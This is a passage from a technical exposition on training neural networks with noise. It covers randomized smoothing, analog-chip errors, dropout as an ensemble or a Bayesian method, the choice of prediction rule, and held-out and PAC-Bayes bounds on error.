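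The narrow-gap explanation for images is still a conjecture, because there is no known efficient way to find the interference distance of real data. The results don't conflict with the test by Cohen and colleagues, who measured certified accuracy. A vote can be right with 51% of the draws, but it needs a much larger share for a useful certified radius, so the best training noise may differ between the vote's accuracy and its certified accuracy. It makes sense to train at several noise levels and compare the models on held-out data, using the predictor and measure that will matter in practice.

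### Some classes lose more than others

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, show that voting under noise can harm some classes far more than others. Suppose the noise-free classifier gives a certain label only inside a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions. A noise draw has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. Once this is well above $R$, nearly every draw lands outside the ball, even from its centre, and the vote never returns that label. For two labels, they prove that the region vanishes when

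$$\sigma > R\sqrt{2/d}.$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image fits in a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$, so the threshold is at most about 0.71 in any number of dimensions. This result applies only if the classifier's region for the label lies inside that ball. Real networks can give the label to points far outside the range of ordinary images, and training with noise makes this more likely.

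The accuracies of the worst and best classes on CIFAR-10 show how much training matters. For the columns without training noise, Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed the networks without retraining them.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Worst class, no training noise | Best class, no training noise | Worst class, matched training noise | Best class, matched training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
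| 0.25 | 0% | 72% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 98% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | – | – | 20.8% | 72.8% |

Training with noise removes most of the damage at low noise levels, but the accuracy gap between classes grows with $\sigma$. Using more noise draws per training image did not solve this problem. In separate runs at $\sigma=0.50$, increasing the draws from 1 to 25 raised the worst class's accuracy from 46% to 52%, but with 50 draws it fell to 0%.

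A low overall $J$ can hide a bad class. If a class makes up a share $q$ of the examples, its single-draw error rate can be as high as $J/(q\ln 2)$. With ten equally common classes and a $J$ of 0.05 nats, the overall limit is 7.2%, but the limit for any one class is 72%. Computing $J$ separately for each class gives a separate bound for each. (Mohapatra and colleagues call the noisy training loss a lower bound on the loss after smoothing, but for log-loss and averaged probabilities it is an upper bound.)

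### Switching the noise on and off during training

Noise can be injected during only part of training. Wiemann and colleagues ran one noisy pass through the data after every five clean passes. The table gives test errors averaged over five random seeds. "Corrupted" is the mean error on standard test images with blur, snow, digital noise and similar damage.

| Model and data | Test images | No added noise | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
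|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 25.7% | 24.9% | 24.8% |
| | Corrupted | 52.6% | 47.5% | 49.3% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Clean | 25.8% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| | Corrupted | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Clean | 20.1% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| | Corrupted | 69.5% | 66.1% | 67.7% |

The gains on clean images are small, but they show that training noise can help even when no noise is injected during prediction. These gains also depend on limiting the effect of the noisy passes. The researchers scaled the noisy updates to 0.4 times the average size of the last clean ones. Without any scaling, Gaussian noise lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images further, to 43.1%, but raised the error on clean images to 27.6%, which is worse than training without noise.

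In another experiment, training alternated between ten passes over clean images and five passes over images in which impulse noise replaced 65% of the pixels. A network stopped during a noisy phase was more accurate on noisy test images than one trained only on noisy images. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that alternating phases helps training escape poor solutions while refreshing what the network learned from clean data. The comparison used one run per schedule, so it is only weak evidence that constant noise is a poor way to reach low error on noisy images.

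The bound holds for any schedule, but the schedule affects how to measure $J$. If training ends with clean passes, the loss from the last noisy pass was measured on earlier weights, and the final model may have a much higher loss under noise.

### Errors that a chip keeps

Running a model repeatedly on one analog chip redraws the read noise but not the programming errors. Write $c$ for a chip's fixed errors and $r$ for its read noise. Averaging the probabilities over many passes on one chip approaches $\mathbb{E}_r[p]$ for that chip's $c$, not the average over all possible errors. Applying Jensen's inequality twice gives

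$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{c,r}[p] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_c\big[-\ln \mathbb{E}_r[p]\big] \;\le\; J.$$

The middle quantity is the loss after many passes on one chip, averaged over chips. $J$ bounds it, but repeated passes recover only the part of the Jensen gap that comes from read noise.

In the earlier example, the mean prediction had a squared error of 1 and the predictions had a variance of 9. Suppose 8 of that variance comes from programming errors and 1 from read noise. Averaging 100 passes on one chip lowers the expected squared error from 10 to 9.01, while averaging one pass on each of 100 chips lowers it to 1.09.

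A buyer with one chip also needs to know how likely that chip is to have a high loss. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $J/t$ of chips have an average loss of $t$ or more. If $J$ is 0.1 nats, at most 20% of chips have an average loss of 0.5 nats or more on the examples used to compute $J$. Testing the particular chip is much more useful than relying on this bound.

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated passes help language models cope with chip errors. Most language models write one word or word fragment at a time and never go back, while diffusion language models start with masked text and fill it in over many rounds. Redrawing the weight errors at every round gave no systematic advantage over keeping a single fixed set, even though redrawn errors might be expected to average out between rounds.

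The diffusion models were nevertheless more robust. Feng and colleagues ran the main matrix multiplications on a cluster of 16 analog chips and the rest of the computation digitally. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3's score fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while the diffusion model LLaDA's fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. They attribute the difference to diffusion models' ability to delay uncertain choices until more of the text is in place. To test this, they forced a small model to fix a word either at the start or eight rounds later. Waiting reduced the mismatch in the resulting text from 0.835 to 0.265. This supports their explanation, though they do not claim this ability is the only cause.

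### Training for a chip's noise

Training with noise can recover some of the accuracy lost to fixed errors. Büchel and colleagues simulated the programming errors of a real 64-core chip and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks, using ten random seeds for each noisy result.

| Model | Original, no chip noise | Original, chip noise | After noisy training, chip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
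| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |

Training recovered about half of the lost accuracy, even though the trained models also had to work with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Limiting the size of the weights during training helped more than injecting noise, and combining the two worked best. With smaller extreme weights, the chip can use more of its electrical range for ordinary weights, so the same errors have less effect.

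The training noise also didn't match the chip's. Büchel and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise whose size depended on the largest weight in each channel, while the chip's errors depend on the value stored in each device. They consider a chip's exact noise impractical to model in training, and it varies between chips. The training loss therefore doesn't bound the loss under chip noise, and the evidence of robustness comes from the separate tests. To get the bound, a user has to recompute $J$ with the chip's noise model or with measurements from enough real chips.

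Noisy training also takes a lot of computation. Training Phi-3-mini, which has fewer than 4 billion parameters, took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors. Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the same setting, with a different average score, to compare noisy training with their method of rearranging the computation without retraining. For Phi-3-mini, the original model scored 72.9%, the trained one 79.7% and the rearranged one 78.4%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 36.4%, 45.5% and 42.8%. Training did best on both models, but it beat rearranging by only 1.3 points on the larger one, Phi-3-mini.

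*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a form of training that takes less computation. It keeps the pretrained weights fixed on the analog arrays and trains only small added matrices, on both the new task and the hardware's errors. The method also reshapes the inputs to reduce errors in the noisy multiplications. The paper reports consistent improvements in log-loss on held-out data across several noise settings.

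### Noisy communication links

Communication links can also combine changing noise with fixed errors. For example, a phone might run the first layers of a network and send the signals to a server, which runs the rest. Receiver noise changes with every transmission, so resending the signals gives a new noise draw. Fading, a change in signal strength along the path, can stay almost constant across several transmissions. It then acts like a programming error, and resending the signals straight away doesn't average it out.

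The server can combine repeated transmissions in two ways. If it runs the remaining layers on each copy and averages the probabilities, $J$ bounds the expected loss of the averaged predictor. If it averages the received signals first, $K$ copies with independent noise reduce the noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/K$. Averaging the signals needs less computation and will often work better, but the remaining layers receive less noise than they did in training. The original $J$ no longer applies, so the user has to measure it again at the lower noise level.

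## Choosing how to predict after dropout training

Users can't turn off the noise in a noisy chip, but they can choose how a network trained with dropout predicts. Most people switch dropout off, but they could instead average the probabilities or the log-probabilities over many noise draws. $J$ bounds the loss of both averages but not of the noise-free predictor. None of these three methods is always best on new data. Averaging does better on language, but much of its advantage comes from making the predictions less confident, and adjusting a single number in the noise-free predictor has a similar effect.

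### Dropout as multiplicative noise

Let $h_i$ be a signal inside the network and $r$ the dropout rate. During training, dropout replaces the signal with

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{m_i}{1-r}\,h_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 with probability $1-r$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $1-r$ keeps the mean at $h_i$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ times the size of the signal, so the noise is a third as large as the signal at a rate of 0.1 and as large as the signal at a rate of 0.5.

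Switching dropout off replaces each random multiplier with its mean, which is 1. Some implementations leave the surviving signals unscaled in training and shrink the weights afterwards, which has the same effect. Either way, a prediction takes one run of the network. Averaging log-probabilities over random draws of the multipliers and rescaling the results gives the averaged-logit predictor described earlier.

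### Dropout as an implicit ensemble

Bagging trains many models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. Dropout resembles bagging with a huge number of subnetworks, one for each choice of dropped units. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, point out that the subnetworks share weights and that most never receive a training step. If dropout is viewed as bagging, the right prediction is an average over subnetworks, and the noise-free predictor approximates the geometric mean of their predictions with little computation.

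They tested the approximation on networks small enough to average the predictions of all subnetworks exactly. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, subnetworks. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-label tasks and ran every subnetwork on every test example. The error rate of the noise-free predictor did not differ significantly from that of the true geometric mean on any task. The error rates of the geometric and ordinary means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points. However, the networks were tiny, and similar error rates do not imply similar log-losses.

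Sharing weights seems to matter as much as averaging. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks on handwritten digits, each with its own resample of the data and one fixed set of dropped units. Together they had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. The comparison favours dropout somewhat, because the separate networks used training settings chosen for dropout.

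Another experiment kept the dropout noise but changed the objective. Each step updated one subnetwork to lower the loss of the whole ensemble's geometric mean, instead of the subnetwork's own loss. This gave no discernible gain in robustness over training without noise. Ordinary dropout minimises $J$, which is the geometric mean's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between draws, and the new objective omits the penalty. The result suggests that dropout helps because it trains every subnetwork to be right by itself, although the new method also used a biased gradient estimate.

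### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference treats the weights as unknown and computes their probability distribution given the data, called the posterior. It then averages the predictions over the posterior. For neural networks, the exact posterior is infeasible to compute, so variational methods search a simpler family of distributions for the closest match.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, use the family that dropout itself creates, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. Let $q$ be such a distribution. For a classifier with $N$ training examples, the variational method minimises

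$$N J + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where the second term measures how far $q$ is from the distribution assumed before seeing the data. Dropout training estimates $J$ with one noise draw per example, and the second term is approximately weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Ordinary dropout training with weight decay therefore already carries out the method. (David McAllester's bound for dropout on unseen data combines the same two ingredients.)

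The Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities over draws from $q$. Gal and Ghahramani call this *Monte Carlo dropout*, but it is the same as the averaged predictor. They also use the spread of the draws to measure the model's uncertainty. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested predictions well beyond the period covered. Both the noise-free predictor and Monte Carlo dropout gave implausible values. The noise-free predictor gave no sign of uncertainty, but the Monte Carlo draws varied widely, which would have warned the user.

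The spread is not a pure measure of what the data leave open. Melis and colleagues cite an objection by Ian Osband that it does not shrink as data accumulate, as a Bayesian posterior's should. A model with one weight shows why. Suppose every example has input 1 and target 1, and the model applies dropout at a rate of one half and multiplies the result by $w$. It predicts 0 or $2w$ with equal probability, so its mean squared error is

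$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2w-1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $w=\tfrac12$. The predictions are then 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, whether there are ten examples or ten million. The dropout rate partly determines the spread, so a user should check it against errors on held-out data before relying on it.

### One training loss for a family of averages

The ensemble view favours the geometric mean and the Bayesian view the ordinary mean. Melis and colleagues show that the training loss cannot decide between them, because it bounds both, along with every *power mean* in between. For an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let

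$$M_\alpha(c) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[p_c^{\,\alpha}]\big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_c M_\alpha(c),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that a noisy model gives to label $c$. The predictor gives label $c$ the probability $M_\alpha(c)/Z_\alpha$. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0 gives the geometric mean.

On an example with true label $y$, this predictor's loss is $-\ln M_\alpha(y) + \ln Z_\alpha$. Two inequalities show that it is at most $J(x,y)$:

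- A power mean never falls as its exponent rises, so $M_\alpha(c) \le \mathbb{E}[p_c]$. As with the geometric mean, it follows that $\ln Z_\alpha$ is at most zero.
- Applying Jensen's inequality to $p_y^{\,\alpha}$ gives

$$-\ln M_\alpha(y) = -\frac1\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}[p_y^{\,\alpha}] \;\le\; -\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p_y^{\,\alpha}] = J(x,y).$$

The table shows this calculation for the earlier two-label example, where the true label has probability 0.9 under one draw and 0.5 under the other, and $J$ is 0.399 nats.

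| Exponent $\alpha$ | $-\ln M_\alpha(y)$ | $\ln Z_\alpha$ | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.399 | −0.112 | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | −0.054 | 0.324 |
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |

When the exponent is 0, all the slack comes from the first inequality, and when it is 1, all the slack comes from the second. Above 1, $Z_\alpha$ can exceed 1 and the proof fails. $J$ bounds the training loss for every exponent from 0 to 1, so someone can train once and then choose the exponent in that range that does best on held-out data.

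### Does the noise-free predictor have the tightest bound?

Melis and colleagues argue that dropout is best seen as a way to train a deterministic model. They consider lowering the dropout rate at prediction time only, to a fraction $\lambda$ of the training rate. Each value of $\lambda$ has its own noisy loss, $J_\lambda$, which bounds the losses of the averaged predictions at that noise level. As $\lambda$ falls, predictions vary less between noise draws, and both inequalities get tighter. At $\lambda = 0$, $J_\lambda$ equals the noise-free predictor's loss. If the mean prediction stays the same as $\lambda$ falls, $J_\lambda$ tends to fall too, which would make the noise-free predictor's bound the lowest.

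If the mean probability of the true label never changes, as the argument assumes, the noise-free predictor and the averaged predictor both give the label exactly that probability. Their losses are therefore equal and only the bound improves, so the argument does not show that the noise-free predictor is better.

In a real network the mean prediction does shift. Melis and colleagues concede this, offer no solution, and rely on experiments. The mathematics does not guarantee that the shift is harmless. In the earlier network with two ReLU units, $J$ is 0.018 nats at the training rate of one half. Halving the rate raises $J$ to 1.18, and switching dropout off raises it to 4.018. The bound is exact at zero noise, but the network predicts terribly there.

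Their main experiment used a trained language model and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They averaged log-probabilities over draws and measured the loss per word on the training data. The loss was 2.878 nats at the full dropout rate and fell steadily as they lowered the rate, to 2.777 at half the full rate and 2.731 with dropout off. Results on other data sets were very similar.

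This is good evidence that the noise-free predictor fits the training data better, but it doesn't support the explanation from tighter bounds. An average of log-probabilities depends only on the mean logits. If the mean logits had stayed fixed, the loss would have been the same at every dropout rate, apart from sampling error. The whole improvement of 0.147 nats must therefore come from the shift in the mean logits, which the argument sets aside as a bias. In these models the shift happened to help. (The 2.878 is also not $J$ itself, which can only be higher.)

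### Averaging, smoothing and temperature

The ranking on held-out data depends on the task. The table gives log-loss per image, character or word. In the last column, the dropout rate at prediction is 0.8 times the training rate.

| Data set | Noise-free | Averaged log-probabilities | Averaged probabilities | Averaged probabilities, less dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
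| Enwik8 (characters) | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | 4.110 | 4.093 | 4.080 | 4.061 |
| Wikitext-2 (words) | 4.236 | 4.235 | 4.228 | 4.203 |

Melis and colleagues suspected that averaging helps with language because it smooths the predictions, moving some probability from likely words to unlikely ones. Log-loss heavily penalizes a model for giving a rare word too little probability. On the Penn Treebank validation data, averaging was worse for words that occur more than 25,000 times, with a loss of 1.68 nats against 1.58 for the noise-free predictor. It was better for words that occur fewer than 20 times, at 8.97 against 9.20. On the training data, the noise-free predictor was better for both common and rare words. Melis and colleagues suggest that MNIST needs no smoothing because its labels are equally common in the training and test data.

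If smoothing is the reason, a kind of smoothing that takes less computation should work too. They divided the logits by a *temperature* before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. They chose the temperature on validation data, without changing the trained weights. The results below are test perplexities ($e$ raised to the loss per word), so lower is better.

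| Prediction rule | Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank, tuned temperature | Wikitext-2 | Wikitext-2, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 58.6 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Averaged log-probabilities | 57.4 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| Averaged probabilities | 56.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Averaged probabilities, less dropout | 55.3 | 55.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

Tuning the temperature closes about four fifths of the gap between the noise-free predictor and the best average on Penn Treebank, and about two thirds on Wikitext-2. The tuned noise-free predictor also does better than averaging at the full dropout rate, which is what most people mean by Monte Carlo dropout. Averaging itself gains little from tuning the temperature, as the smoothing explanation implies.

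The best results came from averaging with less dropout than in training, so the user has to measure $J$ again at the lower rate. Changing the temperature also requires measuring $J$ again, because it changes the probability that each noisy model assigns to the true label. Temperature never changes which label the noise-free predictor ranks first, so it can't reduce the number of errors that predictor makes.

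### Training the noise-free predictor to match the average

Someone who plans to predict without noise can train the network so that switching the noise off changes little. *Expectation-linear dropout*, the method of Ma and colleagues, runs the network twice on each example, once with a noise draw and once without, and penalises the squared distance between the two outputs. The objective is

$$J + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x,\varepsilon) - f(x,0)\rVert^2,$$

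where $f(x,0)$ is the output with the noise off and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their stated aim is to reduce the inference gap, but they compute the penalty from a single noisy draw. By the squared-error identity from earlier, this penalty averages to the squared distance between the noise-free output and the mean noisy output, plus the variance over draws. The method therefore also pushes the noisy models' outputs closer together. Melis and colleagues suggest that both effects may contribute to its gains.

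If the outputs in the penalty are logits, the penalty gives a guarantee. Let $P$ be the mean squared distance between noisy and noise-free logits in the finished model. The mean noisy logits are then at most $\sqrt P$ from the noise-free ones on average, and the earlier bound with the correction term becomes

$$\text{noise-free loss} \;\le\; J + \sqrt{2P}.$$

With $P$ at 0.005, the correction is 0.1 nats. The guarantee does not hold for a penalty on probabilities, because log-loss is arbitrarily steep near zero probability. Ma and colleagues define a classifier's output as probabilities in their analysis. Anyone who has the model can also measure the noise-free training loss directly, with one run per example, instead of relying on the bound.

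The table gives their test error rates, averaged over five repetitions. The averaged predictor used 100 draws.

| Data set and network | Noise-free | Averaged over 100 draws | Noise-free, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three ReLU layers | 1.19% | 1.04% | 1.03% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 12.82% | 12.16% | 12.20% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 37.22% | 36.01% | 36.25% |
| CIFAR-10, All Convolutional Network | 11.18% | 10.58% | 10.86% |
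| CIFAR-100, All Convolutional Network | 35.50% | 34.43% | 35.10% |

On the first three rows, the penalty gives most or all of the benefit of averaging with a hundredth of the computation at prediction time. On the last two rows, it gives about half and a third of the benefit, respectively. *Dropout distillation*, which trains a network to reproduce the averaged predictions, did about as well as the penalty on those two. Strengthening the penalty kept shrinking the distance but did not keep improving accuracy, so $\eta$ needs tuning.

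Averaging made fewer errors than the ordinary noise-free predictor in every row, including on MNIST, where Melis and colleagues found that averaging had the higher log-loss. These results come from different networks, but both could occur in the same network, because averaging can correct a few mistakes while making many correct predictions less confident. The best rule may therefore depend on whether the user cares about errors or log-loss.

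### Dropout in 2025 and 2026

Most large language models no longer use dropout in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from general text. The original 2012 dropout paper used a rate of 0.5. Between 2018 and 2020, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the reports on recent open models such as LLaMA mention none. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout should be left out when a model sees each text only once and hardly overfits. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout. The models trained without it had lower losses and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. They still used dropout for fine-tuning, which passes over a small data set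 several times.

Dropout can help again when pretraining repeats its data. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Dropout at a rate of 0.1 inside the feed-forward layers raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 instead gave a score of 50.0%. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but did not significantly improve the benchmark scores. They tested dropout and strong weight decay separately, so it isn't clear how much dropout adds to a model that already has strong weight decay.

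Other work on repeated data relies less on dropout. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) lists dropout among traditional methods that often fail to prevent severe overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that the best weight decay was 30 times the standard value. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, cut a 257-million-parameter model's validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42 with strong weight decay and retuned training settings. They then added a loss on inputs with randomly masked tokens, which lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317.

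These models also predict with the noise off, so any guarantee for those predictions depends on the form of the training loss. Xu and colleagues minimise the clean loss plus a multiple of the masked loss. Since the masked loss can't be negative, their objective is an upper bound on the noise-free training loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead train on corrupted text alone. Replacing 15% of input tokens with random ones lowered the best validation loss from 4.015 to 3.841. But a context of 20 tokens stays uncorrupted in only about 4% of draws, so a low noisy loss after such contexts guarantees only that the clean loss is at most about 26 times as large.

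Monte Carlo dropout is still one of several ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes its use in machine translation and also covers ensembles and newer methods that put a distribution over a small set of added weights. One of these newer methods converts added weights that are already trained, without retraining, so it suits models that never used dropout. Turning on dropout in such a model adds noise that was absent during training, so $J$ may be very large.

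Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, tested 19 small language models, the largest with 355 million parameters, on 200 true-or-false items. Ten were more accurate with dropout off than with a rate of 0.1. The worst affected model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. They conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is unsuitable for estimating uncertainty in the affected models. However, they scored each of the 100 noisy runs separately and averaged the accuracies, not the probabilities. Their figures therefore describe the single-draw predictor, and the averaged predictor could have done better or worse on the same items.

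## Extending the bound to unseen data

Every bound so far applies only to the examples used to compute $J$, so a low $J$ on the training data guarantees nothing about new examples. The conversions between predictors also hold for unseen data, but applying them there requires an upper bound on the loss or error rate for that data.

The simplest way to bound the error on unseen data is to count errors on held-out examples. PAC-Bayes bounds use only the training data, but they require noise on the weights and are often much looser. Both methods assume that new examples come independently from the same source as the examples used to compute the bound, and that the noise keeps the same distribution.

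### Counting errors on held-out data

The test takes four steps:

1. Fix the trained weights and the noise distribution before looking at the held-out examples.
2. Classify each example with one fresh noise draw.
3. Count the errors, $k$ out of $n$.
4. Find the highest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least $\delta$, such as 5%.

Each example is an independent trial that fails with probability $e$, the single-draw predictor's error rate on unseen data. The count therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the upper limit is

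$$\bar e = \max\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

The limit falls below the true rate for at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible held-out sets. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) points out that no tighter limit is possible for a binomial count.

With 500 errors in 10,000 examples, the measured error rate is 5% and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 5.4%. A vote over noise draws is wrong at most twice as often as a prediction from a single draw, so its error rate is at most about 10.8%.

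Testing the final predictor directly avoids the factor of two. A program that will vote over 25 draws can take the same vote on each held-out example, and 500 errors then give a limit of 5.4% on the vote's error rate. The averaged predictor needs a direct test because a low single-draw error rate does not limit its error rate.

Running ten draws on each of 10,000 examples does not give 100,000 independent trials, because a hard example is hard for most draws. A valid alternative is to record the share of draws that err on each example and average these shares. Define

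$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For an average $q$ of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, the upper limit is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \le \ln(1/\delta)/n$. An average of 5% over 10,000 examples gives a limit of 5.6%.

Reusing one noise draw for the whole test gives a limit only for the model with that noise. This suits the buyer of a single chip, but the limit does not cover other chips. Choosing the best of 100 models on the same held-out data requires a correction. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 is enough, and raises the limit in the example from 5.4% to 5.8%.

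### Why log-loss needs a cap

The average log-loss on held-out data doesn't by itself put an upper limit on the true average loss. If a model has zero loss except on one input in 100,000, where its loss is 100,000 nats, its true average loss is 1 nat. But a test set of 10,000 examples will contain no such input about 90% of the time, and the measured loss will then be zero. Error counts don't have this problem, because one example can add at most one error.

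The usual remedy is to cap the loss. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value, which limits the loss to 11.5 nats. Dividing the capped loss by 11.5 gives a number between 0 and 1, so the kl limit applies. An average capped loss of 0.1 nats on 10,000 examples gives a 95% limit of about 0.13 nats.

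The capped loss is no longer convex, so Jensen's inequality can fail on examples where the average probability of the true label is close to the floor. The conversion to an error rate still holds, because an average probability of 1/2 or less still implies an average capped loss of at least $\ln 2$. Bazinet and colleagues use a smoothed version, which mixes a small share of the uniform distribution into the model's probabilities. This limits the loss to 9.21 nats for ten labels and keeps it convex in the original probabilities.

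Other bounds assume that extreme losses are rare instead of capping the loss. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bound for sub-Gaussian losses, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a Gaussian with a known spread. A finite sample cannot confirm this assumption, because the inputs that produce extreme losses may be too rare to appear in it.

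### A PAC-Bayes bound in full

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user first chooses a distribution $P$ over the network's weights, usually called the prior, without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Training then produces a second distribution $Q$, such as the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. Each noise draw picks one network from $Q$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the following holds for every $Q$ at once:

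$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

- $\hat e$ is the single-draw error rate on the training examples, averaged over $Q$.
- $e$ is the same error rate on unseen data.
- $n$ is the number of training examples.
- $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- $\mathrm{kl}$ is the function defined above for two error rates.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln\big(Q(w)/P(w)\big)$ over weights $w$ drawn from $Q$. It is the description cost, meaning the extra message length, in nats, needed to describe such weights with a code designed for $P$.

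The limit on $e$ is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. With 60,000 training examples, a noisy training error of 2%, a description length of 3,000 nats and a $\delta$ of 5%, the limit is 9.9%. If the description length were zero, it would be 2.3%. A simpler and older form of the bound adds the square root of half the right-hand side to $\hat e$, which gives 17.8% for the same 3,000 nats.

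The bound also holds for other losses between 0 and 1, including a capped and rescaled log-loss. Because the bound holds for every $Q$ at once, training can search for the $Q$ with the lowest limit. The exact value of $\hat e$ is an average over infinitely many networks, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate it from 150,000 sampled networks and add a small allowance for the sampling error.

### More noise costs less but causes more errors

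For Gaussian noise the description cost has a simple formula. Let a trained weight $w$ have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the reference distribution for that weight have mean $w_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The weight adds

$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1+\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right]$$

nats, and the total cost is the sum over all the weights. The last term is the price of moving the weight during training. The others are the price of specifying it more precisely than the reference does. The table shows this second price alone.

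| Noise as a share of the reference ($\sigma/\sigma_0$) | Cost per weight (nats) | Cost for a million weights (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.8 million |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

More noise, up to the level of the reference, lowers the bound's penalty term but raises the training error, so a good bound needs a network that tolerates noise on most of its weights. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of an image classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used the same network's internal activations still reached 84%, so the final layer was the more fragile part.

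The user can't choose $\sigma$ on a noisy chip, but can set $\sigma_0$ equal to it if the noise level is known before training. The KL divergence then comes only from the change in the weights, but it can still be too large for the bound to be useful. If a million weights each move by 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the divergence is 80,000 nats. With 60,000 examples and a training error of 2%, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 77%.

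### McAllester's bound for dropout

*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) gives a version of the bound for dropout. Each weight is zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate, and otherwise equals its trained value $\theta_i$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reference distribution is the same, but with every $\theta_i$ set to zero.

Both distributions choose the dropped weights in the same way, so this choice adds nothing to the cost. A dropped weight costs nothing either, and a kept one costs $\theta_i^2/2$ nats. A weight survives with probability $1-r$, so the total is $\frac{1-r}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\theta$ at once,

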